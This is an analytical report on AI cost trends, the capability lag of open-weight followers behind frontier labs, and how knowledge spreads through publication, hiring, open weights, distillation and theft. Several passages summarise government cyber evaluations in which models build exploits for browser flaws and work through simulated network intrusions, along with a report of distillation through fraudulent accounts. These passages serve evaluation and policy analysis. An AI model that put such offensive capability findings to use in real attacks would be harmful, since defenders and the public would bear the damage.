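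The method probably overstates the speed, though. Newer developers tune their models to the tests, and test questions leak into training data. The method also selects the lowest compute estimate at each level, so it favours estimates that are mistakenly low. A reader who raised several of these objections in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* still agreed that 3-fold was too low for catching up. He expected the compute needed to match a level that DeepSeek had reached with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, while the author expected 20-fold. They disagreed mostly about how far to trust the method.

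| Source | What it measures | Yearly saving in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Record-setting models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best algorithms for their time | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023 to 2025, median and weighted average | 16-fold and 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 across levels |
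| MIRI | Author's overall guess for catching up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | Newsletter author's overall guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

These savings may not reach every developer equally. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If many advances work this way, developers with large budgets get most of the benefit, and a follower who matches an old level with less and less compute moves towards scales where the new methods help less. This concern is plausible but not established, because the largest run in the experiment was many orders of magnitude smaller than a frontier run.

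Better data also accounts for some of the savings, and perhaps most of them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. The compute cost of matching a given level can therefore fall while the data needed to reach it stays expensive.

### What a billion-dollar run would cost in two years

Suppose that training a model to a given level costs $1 billion today and that hardware keeps improving 1.4-fold a year. If algorithms also improve 3-fold a year, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year, to about $57 million after two years ($1 billion / 4.2²).

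| Algorithmic progress a year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $238 million | $57 million | 3.2 years |
| 6-fold | $119 million | $14 million | 2.2 years |
| 16-fold | $45 million | $2 million | 1.5 years |

Although matching today's best model gets cheaper very fast, matching the best model at any later date gets more expensive because the largest training runs keep growing. If their compute continues to grow fivefold a year and better hardware provides 1.4-fold of that, spending has to grow about 3.5-fold a year. A frontier run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $12 billion in two years. If spending instead grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues measured up to 2023, the run would cost $5.8 billion.

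The example counts only the cost of final training runs. At the three companies whose accounts Denain and Wu examined, final runs used between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of R&D compute. At those shares, a company whose final run cost $57 million would spend $250 million to $590 million on R&D compute in total, before salaries and data. The $2 million figure is the most doubtful, because it projects a 16-fold rate over two years when most of the data behind that rate cover less than one year.

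### Who gains from falling costs

Pilz and colleagues turned these trends into a simple model of how AI capabilities spread. The performance a developer gets depends on its compute, which depends on its investment. Over time, each dollar buys more compute and each unit of compute yields more performance. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). A given investment also buys more performance each year, so those who already spend the most move further ahead (the performance effect).

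They illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can build a model with some ability X. As costs fall, the large investor can afford to, and later the company can too, by which time the large investor has moved on to a better model. Eventually the individual can also afford X, but the order among the three has not changed.

Between the first and second steps lies what Pilz and colleagues call the critical period, the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to people who might misuse it. Governments and developers can use it to build defences. In their model its length depends on how much poorer the follower is and how fast costs fall:

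T = ln(R) / ln(g)

R is the leader's budget divided by the follower's, and g is the factor by which cost falls each year, such as 4.2 or 8.4. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget needs 19 months to match the leader's model at 3-fold yearly algorithmic progress, 13 months at 6-fold and 9 months at 16-fold. With a thousandth of the budget, it needs 4.8, 3.2 and 2.2 years. The large disagreement over algorithmic progress therefore changes the window by only a little more than a factor of two. The window opens when the first capable model exists, so if its developers don't notice straight away what it can do, there is less time left to prepare.

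The model assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same improvements and actors can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and publish less about their methods, which lengthens the window before others catch up. Rented access and theft shorten the window, and publishing the weights ends it at once. Overall, Heim and Pilz think leaders may advance faster than poorer groups catch up (*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*).

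The main exception is tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and better ones add almost nothing. Once leaders reach such a ceiling, they stop gaining from the performance effect, while others still gain from the access effect. Even then, a leader may keep its customers through habit or scale. In a contest such as stock trading, where the better model wins, a tiny advantage can still be worth a lot.

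### Why the gap can shrink on one measure and widen on another

Whether a ceiling exists depends partly on how people measure the ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer that triples its investment every year with a "meek" one whose budget stays flat. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.36-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) therefore grows 3.8-fold a year, while the frontier developer's grows 11.4-fold. The gap between them grows without limit.

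Whether the performance gap between the two developers closes depends on how performance is measured. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap closes if the measure has an upper bound, because both developers end up close to the bound. The gap also closes on an unbounded measure that rises slowly enough, which for well-behaved measures means more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. On any faster-growing measure, the gap persists and may widen forever.

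Their example uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in the working time of a skilled human, a model can complete half the time. This length, the time horizon, has no upper limit. The chance of completing a one-hour task does have one, 100 per cent. Fogelson and colleagues start both developers at GPT-4's level in March 2023 and let the frontier horizon double every seven months. On their growth rates the meek developer moves along the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. The constants in their appendix give these values:

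| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier time horizon | Meek time horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Meek success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 3.5 | 6.3 hours | 58 minutes | 83% | 49% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | 100% | 97% |

After ten years the meek developer has almost caught up on one-hour tasks, but its time horizon is still some 200 times shorter than the leader's. The same models produce both results. The choice between them would hardly matter to an engineer who checks an AI's code every hour, but it would matter a great deal to one handing over a project lasting several years. Even on one-hour tasks, the gap grows to about 34 percentage points before it shrinks, so a government that expects convergence could wait a long time for it. Fogelson and colleagues call these figures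 stylised estimates, not forecasts.

Even on a single test, whether a meek model has caught up can depend on the measure. If it succeeds 97 per cent of the time and a rival succeeds 99.97 per cent of the time, it has caught up for any use where both rates are good enough. But it fails a hundred times as often, which matters if every failure is a disaster. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so a developer with a flat budget has to wait years for greater reliability.

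The same distinction matters for dangerous abilities. Guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon is a threshold ability, because once a model can do it, a better model adds less. Such abilities will eventually spread to developers with small budgets. The number of targets an attacker can hit and the speed at which the attacker adapts to a defender have no obvious upper limit, so the richest developers may keep their lead in these areas. The result assumes that some improvements in methods continue to reach everyone. If leaders keep most of them secret, convergence takes longer.

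### The cost of running a model

A model that is cheaper to train can be more expensive to use. The MIRI study compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests. But it was more expensive to use, because it wrote many more tokens before answering, at a similar price per token. Some of the measured progress in training therefore shifts cost from training to inference.

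*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of inference by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Earlier studies found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold, but most counted only the price per token and missed the growing number of tokens that models used. The price fell faster for higher scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

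Part of this fall came from competition between sellers. To remove that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which many companies can host and which therefore sell for little more than the cost of the chips. They then divided out the effect of cheaper hardware and attributed the remaining fall, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with Epoch AI's similar estimate for training and jokes about how neatly they agree, since one measures the cost of running a model and the other the cost of making it.

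Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the improvement over time coincided with higher spending on inference, so a user with a fixed budget per question would have seen progress at roughly half the apparent speed.

How much this matters depends on how many tasks the owner wants done. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 per task on the Intelligence Index, so a billion such tasks would cost about $10 billion. If the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, they will cost $100 million to $400 million in two years. That is 7 to 28 times the $14 million that a final run would cost at 6-fold algorithmic progress. Someone who needs a few thousand answers, such as a criminal looking for flaws in software, could ignore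 the running cost, but it would matter to a state that wants to put AI into its ministries, hospitals and army, or to a defender who has to check every system an attacker might try. Pilz and colleagues point out that large investors can use their extra chips to run more copies of a model, or faster ones, even after others have matched its abilities.

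## How close do cheaper developers come?

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, nearly six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and that OpenAI used about eleven times as much for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. At 35 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the final training runs would cost about $9 million for Kimi K2.5 and $105 million for GPT-5. These figures cover only the final runs, and both companies spent money on much else. Most followers in 2026 also reach nearly the same score as the leader some months later, with far less compute. Researchers disagree about how many months it takes and how much the remaining difference matters.

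### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure a calendar lag by finding when a leading model first reached the follower's score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 scored slightly lower, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. This put Moonshot at least five months behind when it released Kimi K2.6. The lag then grows each day until a follower releases a better model, so it would have passed six months by 28 May if no follower had done so. A lag measured on a release day therefore makes followers look closer than an average over time does.

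Scores are also uncertain, so researchers must decide when two models count as equal. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with earlier leaders. They recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as level with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. By this rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average. When they required the open model's own score to be higher than the leader's, the lag rose to six months.

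The 5 per cent rule favours followers, because noisier scores put the weaker model ahead by chance more often and so make the lag look shorter. The average gap was 8 points (90 per cent interval 7 to 11), or about seven months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. Six months is therefore a better summary of this study than the four months in its headline.

Most of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable proxy for comparing low-budget developers with high-budget ones, because in 2026 the best open-weight models mostly came from Chinese companies with much smaller budgets than the American leaders. The proxy is imperfect because OpenAI and Google also publish weights for some of their smaller models, and Alibaba keeps its largest ones closed.

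### What the measurements found

Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked what AI can do in cyberattacks since 2023. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan.

| Who measured | Follower and date | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
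| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
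| Epoch AI | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

For GLM-5.2 alone, the lag behind closed models ranges from 3.4 to almost 7 months, depending on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the 3.4-month figure, matching GLM-5.2's score of 51 on the Intelligence Index to GPT-5.4. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding flaws in software and breaking encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest call for at least ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex,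 which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The longer test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it came out. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task. The network has no active defenders, so the test overstates what any of these models could do to a well-protected company.

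It is unclear whether followers are catching up. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis on the website Greater Wrong, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Meta's Llama 3 405B, while DeepSeek-R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. AISI measured a lag on cyber tasks of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by the summer of 2026. But Epoch AI's general measure of the lag rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag in October 2026 at 6 to 7 months, close to the top of AISI's summer range. These changes are too small, and the methods too different, to establish a trend.

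### Why the results disagree

Estimates differ most for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's nine tests included two that developers could not easily have trained on: a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

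CAISI combined the results with a method from school examinations. It assumes that model i solves task j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the difficulty of the task. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

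| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 32% | 71% |

The gap between the two models is small on tests where both score near the maximum, and large on tests where scores can still differ. A developer that reports mostly the first three kinds of test will look almost level without falsifying any results. Some followers may also tune their models to public tests, which Epoch AI considers a plausible reason that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones.

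Part of CAISI's job is to advance American leadership in AI, so it has an interest in the outcome. But it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and it ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. Its later results were also mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. On cyber it matched Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, which is also what AISI found on its short tasks. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8.

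Narrow tests can also make developers look closer to the frontier than they are. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reported that Moonshot's new model had "all but erased" the American lead, and cited its Arena rank for front-end coding. The blogger scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the American models it seemed to match were between 7 and 49 days old, and doubted that the benchmarks supported such a short lag.

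The two government institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, asking it to build working attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the best American models averaged 20. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was clearly ahead of earlier open-weight models at this kind of work, but behind the leaders. Its overall cyber rating is less certain than theirs because it comes from a single test.

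Leading companies also withhold some of their best models from general release. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 21 on the same browser test and GPT-5.5 scored 41. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 57. Leaving Mythos out would cut the gap between GLM-5.2 and the top model from 36 points to 19. Measuring the lag against public models therefore understates it by the length of time leaders withhold their best models, and outsiders usually can't tell how long that is.

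*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, November 2026) seems to point the other way. It followed the Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. From July 2024 onwards, the gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53 per cent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 per cent. Part of this could come from leading companies entering several models each, so the study also counted developers. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

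The researchers found that developers improve most where they are weakest. If a developer is 10 points further behind in one category than in another, its next release typically gains about 4.8 points more there. This held after the researchers controlled for a model's overall strength, and they argue that random noise alone does not explain it.

These results are compatible with a lag of six or eight months. A 100-point lead on Arena means users prefer the leader's answer in 64 of 100 comparisons. Because the votes mostly reflect everyday use, developers' scores can be close together on Arena while the leaders stay well ahead on hacking or long programming tasks. Raman and colleagues also measured the gap in points rather than months, and did not separate rich developers from poor ones.

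### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek did more than any other company to spread the idea that frontier AI can be cheap. Its technical report for V3, from December 2024, says that the final run took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of these, 119,000 went into teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 into post-training. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour and multiplied:

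2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

The number of chip-hours is plausible. Epoch AI puts V3's training at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which means the chips ran at about 34 per cent of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers during pretraining, or 17 per cent of their peak for the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek mostly used. The hourly price matters little, since the run would have cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

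V3's training run was cheap, but roughly in line with the trend. V3 took about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and came out 21 months later. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls 3-fold a year, the slowest of the common estimates, matching GPT-4 by then should have taken about a seventh. V3 used slightly more than that but scored 7 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, so it did somewhat better than the trend.

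The $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and experiments, salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. At $35,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and network, the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3 would have cost about $72 million. If final training runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek would have spent $25 million to $58 million on R&D compute for a model like V3.

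DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, by training V3 further. In a paper in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek reported that the extra training took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same hourly price. Some headlines presented this as the full cost of R1, but it excludes the cost of training V3.

The research firm SemiAnalysis published the best-known outside estimate of DeepSeek's hardware in January 2025. It estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it, High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, with servers costing about $1.6 billion and another $944 million to run. DeepSeek has not confirmed these figures, and a large part of them rests on SemiAnalysis's own sources. They also cover several years of use, including trading and serving customers, so they are too high as a price for V3, while $5.6 million is too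 low. A newcomer repeating DeepSeek's work should expect to pay tens of millions of dollars for the model if it can rent chips and already has the researchers, and several hundred million or more to build a company that can do it again every year.

### The followers of 2026

DeepSeek's later models cost more to train, but still little by American standards. The table converts Epoch AI's estimates of training compute into dollars, again assuming $2 per chip-hour and 35 per cent utilisation. The Intelligence Index scores are from October 2026, when the leading model scored 58.

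| Company | Spending on record | One final run, calculated | Latest Intelligence Index score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yearly total unknown | V4 Pro: $15 million | 32 | About 8 months (V4 Pro, April 2026) |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Kimi K2.5: $9 million | 46 | At least 5 months (Kimi K2.6, April 2026) |
| Z.ai | $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025 | GLM-4.7: $7 million | 32 | About 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
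| Alibaba | Spending on models unknown | Qwen3-Max: $24 million, from a speculative estimate | Unknown | At least 5 months (Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, April 2026) |
| Mistral | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025; compute spending unknown | Unknown for recent models | Unknown | More than 13 months (Mixtral 8x22B, April 2024) |

The phone and car maker Xiaomi's spending on its MiMo models is also unknown. The lags come from different tests, so they should not be used to rank the companies. Moonshot, for instance, has the best score of the five but no published lag for Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro. The run costs also don't cover the newest models, which are probably larger.

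Z.ai is the follower with the clearest finances. According to CAISI, its revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022. That is about half what it spent on R&D compute in the year to June 2025, so it depends on investors. Its market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. At that price, selling 5 per cent of the company would raise over $3 billion. A follower with a good model and a public listing may therefore be able to spend much more in 2027 than its revenue alone would allow.

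Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta, is Europe's best-known developer of large models. Its 2025 funding round, led by the chip-equipment maker ASML, was one of the largest for a European AI company, but it would have paid for less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. Mistral's lag in the table dates from April 2024, so it doesn't show where the company stands now. Mixtral 8x22B scored 121 on Epoch AI's index that month, below the 126 that GPT-4 had scored thirteen months earlier.

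### Is four months behind almost as good?

The answer depends on how fast the value of AI rises as models improve. If that value doubles every D months, a follower that is L months behind gets this share of the leader's value at any moment:

share = 2^(−L/D)

| Value doubles every | 4 months behind | 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 25% |
| 7 months | 67% | 45% |
| 12 months | 79% | 63% |

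scaling01 argues from the top row. The length of software task that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, so a follower four months behind can handle tasks only half as long. Value doesn't have to rise in step with task length, however.

Chess shows why both sides can be right. Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap phone now runs a program that can beat the world champion. Someone who only wants to beat humans doesn't need a better program, but an old program loses to the newest one when they play each other.

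Several results support the view that trailing models are good enough for most work. They can be much cheaper: on short cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. Many users also accept models that aren't the best. Raman and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, and found that models within 150 Arena points of the leader handled 70 per cent of the text. A model 150 points behind loses about 70 of 100 comparisons with the leader. Usage also spread across more developers between January 2025 and August 2026, by as much as if the number of equally popular developers had risen 2.7-fold. However, OpenRouter carries only part of the world's traffic, and it probably attracts people who like to compare models.

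Revenue suggests that some customers place a high value on the last few months of progress. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while Z.ai will take in about $210 million in the whole year if it doubles its revenue again. Better models can't explain the entire gap. Anthropic also has more chips to serve customers, many Western companies won't send their data to China, and Z.ai gives away weights that others can host without paying it. But cheaper models that are a few months older have been on sale throughout, and Anthropic's customers have kept paying more.

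Trailing models can be more useful for cyberattacks than their average scores suggest, because an attacker can try again. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. If Kimi K3's true chance is 10 per cent and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give it a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by a leading model. Retrying works only where failed attempts don't alert the defender, and it doesn't help with tasks the model never completes, such as running its own code through the browser flaws. But these limits are changing quickly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, then 6 to 7 months behind the leaders, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

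None of these studies measured military value directly. A model that recognises vehicles in drone footage well enough is still useful when a rival has a better one, and an army may gain more from extra drones than from a newer model. Finding an unknown flaw in an enemy's network before the enemy repairs it depends more on having the better model, so a lead of a few months could decide the outcome. Defenders can also use that lead to find and fix weaknesses first with the best closed models. On AISI's figures, the critical period that Pilz and colleagues describe would last 4 to 7 months for cyberattacks, so a hospital or water company that takes a year to update its systems would still be exposed when it ended.

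## How do followers learn from the leaders, and can those routes be closed?

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months, using about an eleventh of the training compute. Some of that saving came from methods that improved for everyone in the meantime, and some from what Moonshot could learn from the companies ahead of it. Followers gain knowledge and abilities from leaders by six routes, which save different costs.

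| Route | What the follower gets | Main cost it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods, data sets and software | Experiments |
| Knowing that something works | A direction worth paying for | Research that leads nowhere |
| Hiring | Skills and unpublished know-how | Experiments, and years of training staff |
| Open weights | A finished model to build on | Pretraining |
| Distillation | Examples of a stronger model's work | Expert-written data, and trial and error |
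| Theft | The leader's weights or code | The training run, or the research behind it |

### How long it took to copy GPT-3

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights, so anyone who wanted such a model under their own control had to train one. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traced how others did so. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first successful deliberate copy, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. Cottier counted it as a success because it scored only about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on shared tests. He later added that it was very likely much worse overall, so a full copy took longer.

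| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million (90% interval 5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Newer Nvidia chips are up to six times as efficient, which could account for most of the fall in cost. Public software and published methods also made the work easier.

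Compute was still the main obstacle. Rethink Priorities estimated that it cost these projects, on average, about 16 times as much as salaries. Expertise was the next biggest obstacle. A team with $10 million for compute needed only about four people with two years' combined experience of training large models. With $2 million, a team had so little room for mistakes that only the top three to seven laboratories could have succeeded. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, tried to copy GPT-3 but produced only a clearly worse model, trained with a sixth of the compute. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but had not realised how useful very large language models would be. Publicity about GPT-3 sped up the followers more than anything else, including donated compute and free training software.

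These times don't apply directly to 2026. GPT-3's $49 million cost is about a hundredth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, and the GPT-3 paper explained the method in more detail than leading developers now give.

### Papers, rumours and people

A single paper can save a follower a lot of compute. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier estimates that following its advice would cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 about threefold. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that leaders can also copy ideas from followers, such as DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and simplifying reinforcement learning.

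Sometimes it is enough for a laboratory to know that something works, because it can then spend its money on one approach instead of ten. A small academic team knew the outline, but not the details, of the design of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months the team had built RoseTTAFold, which used about half the training compute and scored 80 on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several laboratories also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only two weeks, but OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag was probably longer.

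Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, another developer would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months.

People who change employers take unpublished know-how with them, such as which experiments failed. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and other OpenAI researchers have moved to Mistral. There is no good measure of how much time this saves the new employer. Pay mostly draws people towards the leaders. According to Epoch AI, a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there.

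### Starting from open weights

A developer that starts from someone else's open weights can skip pretraining, the stage that takes the most chips and engineering. Open weights also let far more people use a model. In 2022, only a few companies could build a model like GPT-3, but Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could download OPT-175B once Meta offered it.

Open models can also serve as teachers for other models. The American company Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling itself, then began fine-tuning it on text generated by Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit such use of their models' answers. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough that developers don't need Claude or GPT as a teacher.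 If one follower copies an ability from a closed model, with or without permission, and then publishes its own model's weights, many others can therefore acquire that ability too.

### How distillation works

In distillation, researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from its outputs the student. In the original version, the student learns to reproduce the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Training minimises

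loss = −Σ p(x) × ln q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "Canberra" 90 per cent and "Sydney" 6 per cent after the words "The capital of Australia is". The student learns the answer and also how plausible the alternatives are, so it gets more information from each token than it would from ordinary text.

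Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this authorised distillation. Outside customers usually receive only the finished text, so a developer that wants to learn from a rival's model collects its answers to many tasks, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest token by token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" is a better name for this method.

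Learning from a teacher model helps most on problems that the student can hardly ever solve. If the student succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning needs about 1,000 attempts to find one success to learn from, while the teacher can supply a worked solution in one. The reasoning behind an answer is therefore especially valuable, and many American developers hide it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a strong model can also clean training data or grade a student's attempts. A strong grader is needed to check the translation of a large program into another programming language, for example, but not to check a sum.

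### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, and the last column of the table divides up his estimate.

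| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Tokens, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | About 120 to 320 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | About 30 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | About 1 to 4 billion |

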